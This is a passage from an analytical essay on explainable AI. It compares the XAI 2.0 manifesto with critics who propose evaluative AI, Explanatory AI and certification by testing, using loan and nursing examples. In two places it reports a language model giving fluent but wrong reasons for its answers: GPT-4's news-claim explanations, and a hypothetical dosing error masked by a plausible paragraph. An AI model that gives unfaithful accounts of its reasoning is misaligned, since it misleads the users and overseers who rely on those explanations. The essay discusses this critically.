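This may be the manifesto's most practical idea, but an editing error left the problem out of its conclusion. In both versions, the closing list for this category begins with adjusting explanations to different stakeholders, which belongs to another category, and omits explanations that fail or mislead. A reader who skips to the conclusion will not learn that explanations can make decisions worse.

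### How far the manifesto draws on perception

The manifesto and the perceptual account have developed almost independently. Longo and colleagues never use selection, organisation and interpretation as stages of perception, and their preprint's 277 references do not include RexNet, which Zhang and Lim had published the year before. The preprint cites Brian Lim once, for a 2018 review he co-wrote of research on explainable and accountable systems.

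The ideas that the manifesto and Zhang and Lim's paper share come mostly from Miller. Both accept his view that explanations should be contrastive and selective, and both hold that raw features mean little to laypeople. The manifesto's example of the 20-year-old's highlighted teeth illustrates the same problem with heatmaps that led Zhang and Lim to add cues. RexNet's cues could therefore count as an answer to the manifesto's demand for human concepts. But the manifesto's case for concepts doesn't depend on any theory of perception, so evidence against the three stages would not affect its agenda.

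### Abandoning post-hoc explanation

Some critics think the first generation's main mistake was to explain a model after building it. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* points out that different explanation methods systematically disagree about the same output of the same model, and proposes designing neural networks that people can interpret from the start. The manifesto is close to this position, since its journal version recommends such models over opaque ones whenever possible.

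*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader attack. Its 49 authors include Brian Lim, who co-created RexNet. The paper criticises only post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to give users the right amount of trust. The US defence agency DARPA began a research programme in 2016 to develop such explanations, and the programme did much to establish the field.

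Lim may still support RexNet even though he signed the paper, because the paper excludes models that are interpretable by design. That exclusion covers RexNet's cues and comparisons, which are built into the network, but not its heatmap or its estimates of each cue's importance, which it calculates with standard post-hoc methods.

Afroogh and colleagues list 13 faults, four of them symptoms and nine deeper causes. One symptom is evidence that explanations do not help people trust AI appropriately. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help clinicians notice the bias. That figure does not separate the harm done by the biased advice from any effect of the explanations. They also cite research in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much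 as placebo explanations that contained no useful information. This is stronger evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can create trust.

Another symptom is that some explanation methods describe a model less accurately for some racial or gender groups than for others. Tailoring the wording to each reader, as the manifesto suggests, would not correct this.

### The main arguments for replacing XAI

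The central argument in Afroogh and colleagues is a dilemma:

1. A faithful and complete explanation of a complex model has to reproduce the model's complexity.
2. People cannot understand an explanation that complex.
3. Simplifying it makes it incomplete or false.
4. So no explanation of a complex model can be both true and useful to an ordinary user.

The third step is the weak point because it treats "incomplete" and "false" as similar failures. If the bank tells the applicant that its model would have approved her on an income of £45,000, the statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true and she can understand it. The dilemma does apply to explanations that claim to show how the whole model works, such as a small decision tree used to explain a large network.

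A second argument is that people read explanations of a model as explanations of the world. One of the paper's examples is a feature that a model needs even though it does not predict the outcome on its own. Suppose that thrifty people repay their loans and that age makes no difference. Savings are a poor guide to thrift, because older people have had longer to save. A good model might therefore subtract the typical savings for an applicant's age from her actual savings. To use invented figures, if typical savings were £6,000 at age 30 and £24,000 at age 60, a 30-year-old with £9,000 and a 60-year-old with £27,000 would both be £3,000 above the typical amount for their age.

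An attribution method will correctly show that age mattered to this model. A loan officer could easily conclude that older people are worse borrowers, which is false. The explanation is faithful to the model, but she would be mistaking it for a claim about borrowers. Afroogh and colleagues think such mistakes are hard to avoid as long as vendors sell explanations as reasons for real-world decisions.

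Their third argument is that trust does not require knowledge of inner workings. We trust other people without knowing what their neurons are doing, and people's explanations of their own choices are often wrong. For example, someone may say she chose a seat for the light when she chose it because she is right-handed. Similarly, doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical trials showed that it works.

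The paper proposes four replacements.

| Replacement | What it would do | Closest demand in the manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive AI | Let expert communities test and certify a system's performance | None |
| AI Epistemology | Give claims about AI a rigorous scientific basis | Falsifiability and clear terms |
| User-Sensible AI | Adapt systems to particular groups of users, often through experts | Adjustment to stakeholders and domains |
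| Model-Centered Interpretability | Analyse models faithfully, without claims about the world | Mechanistic interpretability |

Three of the four overlap with XAI 2.0, so the main disagreement is over the first. Afroogh and colleagues would have the bank's customers rely on experts who have checked the model's decisions, much as patients rely on doctors without studying pharmacology.

### Evidence instead of answers

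In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller, whose review brought much of the psychology into the field, proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. An evaluative system would help people weigh their own hypotheses by giving evidence for and against each one, whereas the usual system recommends an answer and then justifies it.

A loan officer might be considering whether an applicant's irregular income is a sign of self-employment or of altered bank statements. The system would list the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the conclusion to the officer. Because there is no recommendation to copy, the officer can't follow a wrong one without thinking. The officer also decides which possibilities to examine. Although Miller's paper is a rival to their manifesto, Longo and colleagues agree with it on this point and cite it in support of their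 own idea of opposing explanations.

Several results fit the proposal. Most of the hospital doctors interviewed by Wang, Yang and colleagues did not want to see the AI's answer first. The students who did best on the law-school questions had read comments on all four options. But they also saw the model's answer, so the experiment did not test evaluative AI.

The main drawback of withholding the model's answer is that people don't see it even when it is correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is better than people at a task, people working with it tend to do worse than the AI alone. An officer who sees only evidence might stray even further from a model that was usually right. She may also examine only the hypothesis she already favours, and a faulty model will give faulty evidence both for and against it. Evaluative AI therefore seems best suited to tasks in which people have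 knowledge that the model lacks.

### Explanations that make sense to the user

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a companion to XAI called Explanatory AI. They argue that practitioners mostly need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" rather than to "How did the algorithm decide?"

The opening example is a system that recommends a change in the dose of a drug. A SHAP explanation might give age a value of +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A nurse would learn more from a short account of how weaker kidneys clear the drug more slowly, what the care guidelines advise, and how this applies to her patient. A language model could write that account, adapt it to the nurse's training and first language, and answer her questions.

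To develop the idea, Meske and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain things, observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. From this they derived ten design principles, which they illustrated with five screen mock-ups. The fieldwork can show what nurses want explained, but not whether such explanations would reduce their mistakes.

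One of the proposal's principles is to favour "contextual plausibility" over exhaustive detail about the algorithm where appropriate. This risks the white-box paradox. Suppose the system raised the dose because someone had typed the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. A language model asked why the recommendation makes sense could write a convincing paragraph about kidneys and guidelines, and the nurse would have less reason to check the weight than if she had seen no explanation. Meske and colleagues recognise that how to keep explanations faithful, and who is responsible when they are not, are open questions. They also allow designers to combine their approach with XAI methods. In this example, a list showing that weight had the largest effect would be more useful than the paragraph.

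A model can explain its answer fluently and still give the wrong reasons. In a study cited by Afroogh and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the reliability of news claims, and a quarter of its explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct verdicts. A user who checked only the verdicts would not have noticed these errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

### Replies open to a defender of XAI 2.0

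A defender of explanations can argue that certification by testing outputs shows only how often a system is right on cases like those in the test. The horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark would have passed a test on photographs with the same watermark, and its fault was found only with a heatmap. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations help developers find such faults, and would keep explanations for that purpose under another name. But users are often the people best placed to recognise a bad reason. A radiologist would know that a mark on a scan comes from their own hospital's equipment, which a developer might not know.

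The comparison with acetaminophen also leaves out the individual case. A certificate can show that a loan model is right 90 per cent of the time, just as a trial can show that a drug is safe for most patients. But the certificate doesn't help an applicant who suspects that she is in the other 10 per cent. To contest her refusal, she needs to know something about what it depended on.

Even a perfectly accurate model would not remove this need, because its route to an answer may be logically correct and still be discriminatory or illegal. Longo and colleagues make this point when discussing the power imbalance between individuals and companies, and it counts against Afroogh and colleagues' later argument that a system that is always right needs no explanation in practice. A bank could predict defaults accurately by using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, and checking its predictions against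 later repayments would not expose this. Longo and colleagues add that explanations are not enough here. People also need a way to challenge the decision, and the bank should have to justify it.

The agenda is harder to defend on progress. It lists 27 unranked problems and gives no criteria for success, so it is hard to say what result would count against it. Research on most of the psychological problems has advanced since 2023, but usually through single experiments with students or online workers, and often with mixed results. Critics can fairly ask how many more years the field should have before banks and hospitals spend the money on testing systems instead.

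A bank could combine these approaches by certifying the model's overall accuracy, giving its officers evidence for and against each application, and telling refused applicants what would have changed the outcome. Each would need its own test, because an explanation that helps an applicant contest a decision may not help an officer make a better one.
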